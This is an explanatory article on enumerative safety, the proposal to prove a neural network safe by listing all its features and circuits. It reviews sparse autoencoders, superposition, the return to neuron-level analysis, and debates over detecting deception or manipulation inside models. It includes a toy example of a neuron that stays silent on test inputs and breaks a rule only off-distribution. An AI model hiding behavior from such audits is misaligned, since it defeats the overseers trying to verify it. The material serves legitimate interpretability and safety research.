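# Enumerative safety and the complete reverse engineering of neural networks

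## Background on neurons, features and circuits

Enumerative safety is a proposal for showing that a neural network is safe by listing every feature and mechanism inside it and checking that none of them produces a behavior the network's developers have ruled out. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that studies how a network computes its outputs from its inputs. The field exists because engineers write a training procedure, and that procedure, rather than a person, sets the numbers that determine what the network does. There can be hundreds of billions of these numbers, and nobody has written down what any of them is for.

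### From tokens to predictions

Most of the networks discussed here are transformer language models, the kind behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Given some text, such a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses a test sentence in which Alice and Bob go to the store and Alice then gives a snack to somebody. A competent model assigns a high probability to "Bob" as the next token.

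The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes everything after that as a series of additions to this vector and calls the running total the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice. The residual stream has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

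The first addition comes from attention, which moves information between positions in the text. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head gives every position so far a share of its attention (the shares add up to one), mixes information from those positions in those proportions, and adds the result to the current position. In the snack sentence, attention has to bring the name "Bob" forward to the last word, because the vector there starts with no information about Bob.

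The second addition comes from a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which treats each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give its standard form:

added vector = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here h is the residual stream at one position, W₁ and W₂ are tables of numbers, and b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants. σ is a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. After the last layer, one more table converts the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities.

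The numbers in those tables are the network's weights, which training sets and which then stay the same for every input. The numbers the network computes along the way, such as h, are its activations, which change with the input. For example, the smallest transformer in the 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues has no layers, and converts a token to a vector and the vector straight back to scores. Its activations depend only on the current token, so its weights can at most store which tokens tend to follow which, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". GPT-3, a large model of the time, has 96 layers between those two steps.

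### Neurons and features

A neuron is one hidden unit of a layer. In an MLP, it is one entry of the middle vector σ(W₁h + b₁), so its output on any given token is a single number. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer whose residual stream has 128 entries and whose MLP has 512 neurons. Each neuron therefore has 128 incoming weights, which determine when it becomes active, and 128 outgoing weights, which determine what it adds to the residual stream.

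Some neurons stand for one thing, more or less, while others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the image classifier InceptionV1 and found neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle, and others that respond to dog heads. They also found a polysemantic neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images optimized to excite this neuron show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so it isn't detecting some subtle quality that cats and cars share. Bricken and colleagues describe a polysemantic neuron in a language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

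A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents internally, such as the presence of a curve or that a passage is in Arabic script. Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons, and that the feature is more strongly present the further the activations lie along that direction. A single neuron is the special case in which the pattern involves only one neuron. It is hard to define the term more precisely. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), objects to calling any function of the input a feature, since "car or cat" would then count as much as "car". Restricting the term to properties that people can name would be too narrow, because it would exclude anything the network represents that people have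 no concept for.

### Three features in two neurons

One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that this happens in very small networks. They trained each network to compress a list of feature values x into a shorter list h = Wx and then recover x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where Wᵀ is the matrix W with its rows and columns swapped.

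With three equally important features and two hidden neurons, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. Feature A gets the direction (1, 0), feature B gets (−0.5, 0.87) and feature C gets (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature back, the network multiplies the two activations by that feature's direction, adds the products, and sets a negative result to zero. (The constant b is zero here, for simplicity.)

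| Features present, each at strength 1 | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B only | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network recovers a feature perfectly when it is the only one present. The other two directions each read −0.5, but ReLU sets these readings to zero. This is why superposition is useful in a network with ReLU but never in a purely linear one. When A and B occur together, they interfere, and each reads at half its true strength. When all three features are present, their patterns cancel, so the network represents this input the same way as an empty one.

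Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each of the three features is present 5% of the time, independently of the others. Then only about one in twenty of the inputs that contain any feature contains more than one, so the network can represent a third feature with only occasional errors. Elhage and colleagues found the same dependence in larger toy networks with 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions. When features were present most of the time, the network represented the five most important and dropped the rest. As features became rarer, it represented more of them, using directions that were not orthogonal.

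Neuron 1 in the table changes whenever A, B or C changes, so it is polysemantic, and looking at it alone can't distinguish the three. The features are still present as directions in activation space. Researchers still dispute how far this picture holds for large language models. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition.

### Circuits

Features are what a network represents, and a circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues traced a car detector to the features of the layer before it. The detector has strong positive weights from window detectors at the top of its field of view and from wheel detectors at the bottom. Once a researcher knows what the neurons at both ends of a weight respond to, they can interpret the weight. Here, the positive weights from the wheel detectors mean that wheels at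 the bottom count as evidence for a car.

In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, instead of keeping a neuron that detects only cars. This mixing is a serious obstacle to reading circuits, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations at once.

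The parts of a transformer circuit can be features, attention heads or entire MLP layers. Barez and colleagues distinguish two ways of looking for circuits. Some researchers pick a task, such as completing the snack sentence and hundreds like it, and search for the smallest set of parts that still performs it. Others take a single input and trace which features led to which, up to the token the model predicted.

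### Sparse autoencoders

If features are overlapping directions, researchers have to find those directions themselves, because nothing in the network labels them. The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. The version described below is the one that Bricken and colleagues used.

1. The researchers run the language model on a large body of text and record the activations at one place in it. Each recording is a vector x. In this case x held the outputs of the 512 MLP neurons, and the training set contained about 8 billion such vectors.
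2. The autoencoder passes x through a layer much wider than x itself. Each unit i in this layer computes fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ), where eᵢ is a learned direction and b and cᵢ are learned constants. For a typical x, nearly all of the fᵢ come out as zero.
3. The autoencoder builds a reconstruction x̂ out of the few units that are active. Each unit has its own output direction dᵢ, and x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … and so on through the whole layer.

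Training adjusts all the learned numbers to make the following loss small, on average over the recorded vectors:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which training reduces by bringing x̂ closer to x. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with the total activity in the wide layer and is weighted by the constant λ. Counting the active units would measure sparsity more directly, but a count doesn't change when a unit's activity changes slightly, so gradient-based training would get no signal from it. The directions dᵢ must all have length 1. Otherwise, halving every fᵢ and doubling every dᵢ would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

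The set of directions dᵢ is the dictionary, and each dᵢ, together with the unit that switches it on, is a dictionary entry. Each entry is meant to match one feature of the original network. The triangle shows why the penalty helps. Take the activations (−0.5, 0.87), which mean "B only". A dictionary with an entry along B's direction can rebuild them with one unit at strength 1, for a penalty of λ. A dictionary whose entries point along the two neurons needs two units, at strengths 0.5 and 0.87, for a penalty of 1.37λ. The penalty also makes the autoencoder slightly underestimate a feature's strength and leave a small part of the activations unreconstructed, because even with the right entry available, the loss (1 − f)² + λf is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2 rather than at 1.

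Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 entries on the same 512 neurons, and looked most closely at one with 4,096. One of its entries is active mainly on Arabic script. Such text made up only 0.13% of the model's training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the entry was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron is active mainly on Arabic script. The neuron whose activity most closely matches the entry's responds to a mixture of languages other than English.

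A dictionary entry is a list of numbers that someone has to interpret. When there are thousands of entries, researchers usually leave this to another language model. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 read passages on which an entry was active and write a short description. A model then used the description to predict the entry's activations on other passages, and the entry's score was the correlation between predicted and actual values. Of the first five entries in one dictionary, the one described as the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55. The one described as actions by a subject or object scored −0.11, meaning its description predicted activations worse than chance. A list of entries with such descriptions is a feature catalogue.

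### Ablation

A good description of when an entry is active doesn't show that the network uses it. The autoencoder is trained only on activations, so an entry could reflect a pattern in the text that plays no part in the model's predictions. The basic test is ablation, which means removing a part and seeing what changes. To ablate a dictionary entry, researchers run the model up to the relevant layer, compute the entry's activation fᵢ, replace x with x − fᵢdᵢ, and run the rest of the model as usual. When Bricken and colleagues did this to the Arabic entry, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. When Cunningham and colleagues removed an entry that is active on apostrophes, the prediction that fell the most was the letter "s", as expected from words like "let's". The same test works on a neuron, an attention head or a whole circuit.

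Activation patching is similar, but it replaces a part's activation with the value it takes on a different input. Cunningham and colleagues ran the model on the snack sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", saved the activations of the dictionary entries, and inserted a few of them into the run on the original sentence. The fewer entries needed to make the model's predictions match those for the altered sentence, the more precisely the dictionary isolates the relevant information.

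### The ambition to reverse engineer a whole network

Olah and colleagues, who started this line of work, wanted to explain more than single behaviors. In 2020 they asked what would happen if researchers were willing to spend thousands of hours "tracing through every neuron and its connections". They made three claims, which they called speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. The same month, the online journal Distill opened a series of articles around the project. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, which the organizers thought was few enough for a group to go through one at a time.

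In 2021, Elhage and colleagues compared reverse engineering a language model to recovering human-readable source code from the machine instructions of a compiled program. They hoped that success would help explain known safety problems and perhaps anticipate those of future models, though they considered full reverse engineering of realistic models "a very long way" off. The 2024 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* describes the goal as a complete specification of a network's computation, possibly one as explicit as pseudocode.

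In Olah's analogy between neural networks and compiled programs, the weights correspond to the program, the architecture to the processor that runs it, the activations to memory, and a neuron or feature direction to a variable. Nobody can learn what a program does by trying every input, since even a hundred yes-or-no inputs allow about 10³⁰ combinations. Programmers can still understand it because the code is a finite description that covers all of those cases, and a network's weights are a finite description too. But a weight only relates one activation to another, so a reader can't interpret it without knowing what the activations represent. Interpretability researchers therefore have to divide the activations into variables and work out what each one represents, as someone reverse engineering a program does with its memory.

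This is why researchers have put so much effort into finding features, and why sparse autoencoders caused such excitement. Bricken and colleagues wrote that they saw no way to "understand, search or enumerate" the space of a model's internal states without first splitting it into independent components that people can understand one by one.

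## The argument from a complete list of features to safety

The idea of using such a list to argue that a model is safe goes back to "The Strategic Picture of Superposition", a section of the 2022 toy-model paper by Elhage and colleagues. They wanted to be confident that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive or manipulate people, but it was unclear how anyone could show this. They thought that listing all of a model's features would help, because it would provide "a universal quantifier over the fundamental units of neural network computation". A universal quantifier is the logical term for "for all". With a full list, researchers could begin to say that certain kinds of circuit don't exist anywhere in a model.

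The name "enumerative safety" is a little newer. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) that the strategy was doomed, attributes it to the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda.

### What testing leaves open

"This model never manipulates its users" is a universal claim. One transcript of manipulation refutes it by proving the existence claim that the model sometimes manipulates its users, but no number of transcripts without manipulation can prove the universal claim.

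Suppose a developer tries a million prompts, picked at random from ordinary use, and sees no manipulation. The developer can then be 95% confident that the true rate is below about three in a million. If the model then answers a billion prompts, about 3,000 manipulative answers would still be consistent with the test. This estimate only applies to prompts like those in the test, and people who want to misuse a model will look for different ones. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that the only way to discover a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) is to find it empirically. He thinks developers might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically if they could look inside models.

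A tester also has to know what to look for. Someone who has never considered that a model might flatter its users won't write a test for flattery, but would come across the entry for it when reading a complete list. This is why Elhage and colleagues thought a list would help with "unknown unknowns", meaning safety problems that nobody has thought of yet.

### A model has to represent deception

Elhage and colleagues point out in a footnote that a model that represents the world has to represent the bad behavior in it. For example, a model couldn't summarize a crime novel or recognize a scam email without some representation of deceit. A safety test therefore can't require that the list contain no deception feature. They suggest a subtler claim: "all 'deceptive behavior' features do not participate in circuits X, Y and Z."

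They don't say what X, Y and Z would be. A natural candidate is whatever circuit determines what the model tells its user. The list would then have to cover the connections between features as well as the features themselves, making it much longer. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, reaches a similar view from experiments. It reports features related to deception, power seeking, sycophancy and unsafe code, but describes them only as plausibly useful for safety, and adds that a truly satisfactory analysis would probably require understanding the circuits they take part in.

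Segerie's main objection to enumerative safety is that no feature is dangerous in itself. A system with a feature that responds to pictures of guns might be dangerous, or it might just be good at spotting guns. This is a strong objection to searching a list for bad features, but a weaker one to the footnote's version, in which a system may have the gun feature and researchers check what it connects to.

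### Three routes to a full list

In a network without superposition, each feature has its own neuron, so listing the neurons lists the features. Conversely, if researchers know every feature's direction, they can usually "unfold" the network's activations into those of a larger network without superposition. They do this with compressed sensing, a set of methods for recovering a long list of mostly zero values from a shorter one. In the triangle example, unfolding turns the two activations back into values for A, B and C. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat listing the features and "solving superposition" as the same problem, and they describe three ways to solve it.

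One approach is to train models without superposition. This is easy in toy models, where a penalty on the hidden layer's total activity is enough, although the network then performs worse. In a language model, performance could drop much further because so many of the features are rare. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models have learned about some of the paper's own authors, whose names presumably appear far less than once in a million tokens. Without superposition, a model of the same size would have to drop many such features. Mixture-of-experts models might lose less performance because they run only a fraction of their neurons on each token, so they can have more neurons for the same amount of computation.

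Another route is to leave the model alone and find the directions afterwards, which is what sparse autoencoders later tried to do. This can't harm the model's performance, but nobody knows in advance how many features there are to find. The computation is also huge. For a large language model, it could mean starting with a table of activations for millions of neurons on billions of tokens and factoring it into something perhaps a thousand times larger. The last route is a hybrid, in which developers train a model to have less superposition and then decode what remains.

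"Toy Models of Superposition" describes all three approaches to solving superposition as feasible for toy models but seeming very difficult for large ones. The main reason it gives for hope is that superposition in the toy models appeared and disappeared abruptly as conditions changed. It was completely absent under some conditions, so it might be possible to eliminate it rather than just reduce it.

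"Toy Models of Superposition" found that in some toy models, features that tended to occur together had directions at right angles, so they didn't interfere with each other. A researcher who looked only at a narrow kind of input could therefore get a clean account of what the network does there. But a safety claim needs an account that holds for all inputs the model might encounter, including those unlike its training data, and the paper says these local accounts seem unlikely to add up to one.

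### *Interpretability Dreams*

Olah (2023) returned to the idea in *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note about the long-term goals of the field. Its example claims are "a model will never lie" and "a model will never manipulate us". Machine learning normally deals with averages over some distribution of inputs, while these claims are about the worst case and about inputs from outside the distribution. The problem might be slightly easier if only "deliberate" failures matter, though Olah offers no definition of a deliberate failure. A complete set of features would provide something to enumerate over that covers all of the model's behavior "in some sense". Olah calls this "a vague, highly speculative idea" with a significant chance of not working.

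The note also discusses what to do if the list is too long for anyone to understand, which the 2022 paper barely covered. Olah hoped that the features would fall into families, like the entries in a large database. Anthropic researchers had already found neurons that seemed to respond to a particular token in a particular language. If there were 50,000 tokens and 20 languages, that pattern would account for a million features, and a reader could understand them all from one rule and two short descriptions. Olah also expected related features to have stronger connections to one another. If they do, researchers could use the weights to sort them. Most of the evidence for this kind of organization came from image classifiers, because superposition makes it hard to see in language models.

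### The premises

Neither text sets the argument out step by step. It seems to need six premises:

1. **There are definite units.** The network's computation divides into features and mechanisms in a way that doesn't depend on who is doing the dividing.
2. **The list can be completed.** Researchers can find all of these units, and can tell when they have done so.
3. **The list holds for unseen inputs.** No unit stays hidden until some input that nobody tried while making the list.
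4. **Understood parts give an understood whole.** Someone who knows what each unit does and how the units connect can work out what the network will do.
5. **The forbidden property is recognizable in the list.** If the network could deceive someone, for example, some entry or connection would show it.
6. **The check is affordable.** People, perhaps with the help of other AI systems, can carry it out at a bearable cost while the model is still in use.

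If the first five are true, a network that passes the check lacks the forbidden behavior. The sixth determines whether anyone can ever run the check. A universal claim, such as the claim that a network contains no deceptive circuits, needs all six. Showing that one such circuit exists doesn't require most of them, and the finding is important even if the rest of the network is not understood.

Segerie doubts several of the premises. "Feature" still had no agreed definition in 2023, which is a problem for the premise that features are definite units. Segerie also thinks the dangerous properties of models are high-level abilities made of parts that are harmless on their own. A model's awareness of its own situation, for instance, might consist of features for the date, the location and what its users need. In a reply to Segerie, *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* (2025), Dmitry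 Vaintrob agrees that a complete neuron-level understanding is unlikely but argues that safety may not require one.

### A network small enough to check

Elhage and colleagues trained one network for which all six premises hold. It takes three numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each between −1 and 1, and returns their absolute values. It has six hidden neurons. After training, and after rescaling the weights in a way that doesn't affect the outputs, they are:

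| Neuron | Weight to output 1 | Weight to output 2 | Weight to output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(−x₁) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(x₂) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ReLU(−x₂) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ReLU(x₃) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU(−x₃) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For x₁ = −0.4, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.4, so output 1 is 0.4.

Suppose the rule is that x₃ must never affect output 1. The network represents x₃, just as a language model represents deception, so we can't establish the rule by showing that x₃ neurons are absent. But only the last two neurons depend on x₃, and both have a weight of 0 to output 1, so the rule holds for every possible input, including ones far outside the training range, such as x₃ = 1,000,000. Checking this meant reading six neurons and looking up two weights, and it gave stronger evidence than a million test runs would have.

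Suppose we add a seventh neuron, ReLU(x₃ − 5), with a weight of 1 to output 1. This neuron is always zero on inputs between −1 and 1, so the network passes every test in that range. With x₁ = 0.5 and x₃ = 7, output 1 is 2.5 instead of 0.5, which breaks the rule.

Anyone reading the weights would notice the extra neuron, but researchers who make their list from activations, as with a sparse autoencoder, could miss it. Suppose their analysis data, the inputs on which they run the network while building and checking the list, come from the training range. The seventh neuron outputs zero on all of these inputs, so the autoencoder has nothing to reconstruct and learns no entry for it. The researchers get the same six entries as before, check them correctly, and still reach a false conclusion, because one premise, the one about unseen inputs, has failed.

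Reading the weights directly would be safer, but superposition makes this difficult in larger networks. Elhage and colleagues also trained a network to compute 100 absolute values with only 40 neurons. Every neuron handled a single input when each input was nonzero 30% of the time, but every neuron was highly polysemantic when each input was nonzero 0.1% of the time.

The weights between inputs and outputs also stop being exactly zero. In one observed pattern, a neuron has weights of 2 from input a and −½ from input b, and weights of ½ to the output for a and 2 to the output for b. If b is −1 and a is 0, the neuron's value is ½. It correctly adds 1 to the output for b but also adds ¼ to the output for a, which should be zero. (Interference in the other direction would be much worse, but a second neuron suppresses it.) A rule that b must never affect the output for a is therefore strictly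 false, and whoever does the check has to decide how large an effect is acceptable.

### Lists and combinations

The argument so far treats features as separate items, like the rows of the table. A common objection is that capable models also represent things by combining a few variables, and that a list can miss this structure. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) calls this kind of combination composition and distinguishes it from superposition.

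*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (Chughtai and Bushnaq, 2025) gives an example with blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. The model has one variable for color and another for shape, and its later layers read the two separately. Blue, red, square and circle each have a direction of length 1, all at right angles. An autoencoder with one entry for each of these directions needs two active units to describe a blue square, at a sparsity penalty of 2λ. If it instead has an entry pointing halfway between "blue" and "square", it needs one unit at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favors a dictionary of four colored shapes, with no entry for color.

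This matters if the rule being checked is about color. A commenter on the essay replied that nothing is lost, because adding up the effects of "red square" and "red circle" gives the effect of red. That works if both entries are in the dictionary. But if the analysis data contained no red circles, nothing would lead the dictionary to include an entry for them, while the model could still handle a red circle by combining two variables it already has.

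Combinations also make the list much longer. Lewis Smith, in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), notes that three colors and three shapes can give nine entries, one for each combination, instead of six. Ten variables with ten values each have 100 values to list but ten billion combinations. An autoencoder could keep finding new entries as researchers enlarged it, without getting any closer to the ten variables.

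Chughtai and Bushnaq argue that the activations at a single layer can't show whether the model uses the colored shapes or the separate variables, because that depends on what later layers do with them. They don't claim that this rules out a useful list, and they suggest using information from the weights or from several layers at once. However, they doubted that any public method in its standard form could handle all of their examples.

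## What should be listed

Researchers choose how many entries an autoencoder divides a network's activations into. But checking every entry covers the network only if the entries are the network's own units. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its units breaks down into smaller ones).

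### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues compared eight autoencoders, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 entries, for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They took entries from a larger dictionary and added them to a smaller one, which they call stitching. If adding an entry improves the reconstruction, the smaller dictionary was missing information that the entry contains. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information and the combined one counts it twice.

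Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest. One of these 657 is active on the phrase "make sure". On text where it is active, the smallest dictionary's reconstruction error rises from 2.7 to 3.3, while the larger one's rises from 2.2 to 2.5. So the smallest dictionary was incomplete, and each of the next few sizes also had entries that the size below it lacked.

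To find out whether entries are atomic, the researchers trained another autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 dictionary entries instead of on activations. It had to rebuild each direction from an average of about four of its own 2,304 entries. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of an entry's pieces, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original entry out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

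This is good evidence that large dictionaries contain compounds, but weaker evidence that the compounds are nothing but their parts, because the second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions. Whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists might be in the remaining 45%. The study also covered only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

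### Different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested uniqueness by training two autoencoders, each with 32,768 entries, on one MLP of the small open model Pythia 160M. They used the same text in the same order for both and changed only the random seed, which determines the starting weights.

They then paired the entries of the two dictionaries one to one to maximize the pairs' overall similarity. A pair counted as shared if its members had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both in the directions that activate them and in the directions they write. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) Only 42% of the entries were shared. For dictionaries with 131,000 entries on a layer of Llama 3 8B, a larger model, 30% were shared.

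Even with nine dictionaries, about 35% of the entries in any one dictionary still had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these entries made sense. For example, one dictionary had an entry for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 out of 1, but the closest match in another dictionary was about something else. A developer who searched one dictionary for an entry about, say, forged signatures might find nothing because of the random seed used to train it.

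Some of the instability comes from the type of autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose mostly used a newer kind that keeps a fixed number of the most active entries and sets the rest to zero. Autoencoders with the sparsity penalty described earlier overlapped more between runs, and previous studies of small ones on GPT-2 had found over 90% overlap. Longer training also increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it, so scale may not solve the problem. The training loss has many local optima, so two runs can arrive at different ways of dividing up the same activations. There might still be one correct division that the autoencoders fail to find.

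### Good descriptions of a random network

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether keeping the entries with the best descriptions would pick out the real features. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights, which had learned nothing. A language model described a sample of the entries, then used each description to judge whether the words marked in a passage were the ones that had activated the entry.

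In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, although the gap was wider in the smallest models. As a control, the researchers ran the trained model but replaced each token's vector with fresh noise at each occurrence, and the scores fell close to chance.

A random network still preserves some of the structure of its input, since the same token starts from the same vector each time. Entries for the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while entries for the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The descriptions of the random networks weren't wrong, but a high score doesn't show that an entry reflects anything the network learned.

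*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such results to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper recommends testing every explanation against explicit alternatives.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith's 2024 essay questions whether there is a correct list of features for any method to find. Smith accepts the well-supported claim that networks represent many properties as directions. The strong feature hypothesis goes further, holding that the whole computation consists of such directions and that each has a meaning people can understand in isolation. Listing and checking all the features only makes sense as a strategy if something like this hypothesis is true.

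Smith questions what counts as a single concept. "Dog" could be one concept or a collection of breeds, and it's unclear whether a network with a dog feature should have a separate one for greyhounds. Smith also raises doubts about internal bookkeeping. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which is essential to the computation but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a network had a feature like this, someone who looked only at the passages that activate it probably couldn't interpret it.

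Smith also borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a system can know something tacitly. A chess network probably represents the board explicitly, but its knowledge of how knights move could consist entirely of many small circuits that together produce legal moves, with no direction that represents the rule. If a tendency to mislead users were tacit in this way, a complete list of features wouldn't include it. Smith offers these as reasons for doubt and doesn't show that any particular language model works like this.

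### The return to neurons

Neurons avoid the problems with seeds and dictionary sizes because the architecture fixes how many there are and researchers don't need to train a second network to find them. The field moved away from neurons because so many of them looked polysemantic. Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce the original evidence for this in InceptionV1. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it had been misread.

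Part of that evidence was the car feature that seemed to be spread over a set of dog neurons. The researchers had thought the network was storing the feature there for later layers to read. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network reads that combination. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata also thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both have. In 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues concluded that it wasn't detecting anything the two had in common.

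The retraining experiments are more persuasive than these reinterpretations. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained a version with newer architectural features but the same size and training data, and found that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. In versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. Superposition predicts instead that a network short of neurons will represent unrelated things with the same neuron.

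A polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways polysemanticity can arise. In one, the features are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons. If feature A has the direction (0.7, 0.7) and feature B has (0.7, −0.7), both neurons respond to both features, even though there are as many neurons as features.

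Neurons in language models can have large negative activations as well as large positive ones, so preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B treat these as two separate poles of the neuron. Cammarata estimates from these audits that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

What counts as one job is partly a matter of judgment. During training, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata regards this as natural growth rather than an arbitrary mixture. The percentages also depend on how weak a response the researcher includes. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

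### Experiments on neurons

The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those experts to zero on each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. A neuron that is weak on one token can be strong on another, so this doesn't mean that 92% of the neurons are useless.

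They next sorted each neuron's activity into modes, according to which parts of the network drove the neuron and what later parts did with its output. Most neurons had a single mode or one with much more effect than the others, but they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since the description "sports" would be good enough for a neuron that responds only to golf. A harder test was to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token from its description. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. The descriptions also let a model write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which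 would be difficult if the descriptions fitted the examples only by luck.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. A neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but its output has one meaning. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they also use neurons to detect harmful text.

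In the experiments on facts, making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represented related concepts. A list with one line per neuron could therefore be accurate and still omit a fact the model has learned.

There is also evidence that circuits made of neurons can be small. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder entries do. On a grammar task, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behavior.

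### Replies

According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch and thought it made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. "Hunch" seems a fair description of the 90% estimate, but Potts was responding before Tigges and colleagues published their experiments, which are harder to dismiss.

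testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, goes back to the reasons for doing this research at all. People wanted to anticipate problematic behavior in unexpected situations, including ones unlike the training data, so it matters a great deal which text the researchers use to test their neurons.

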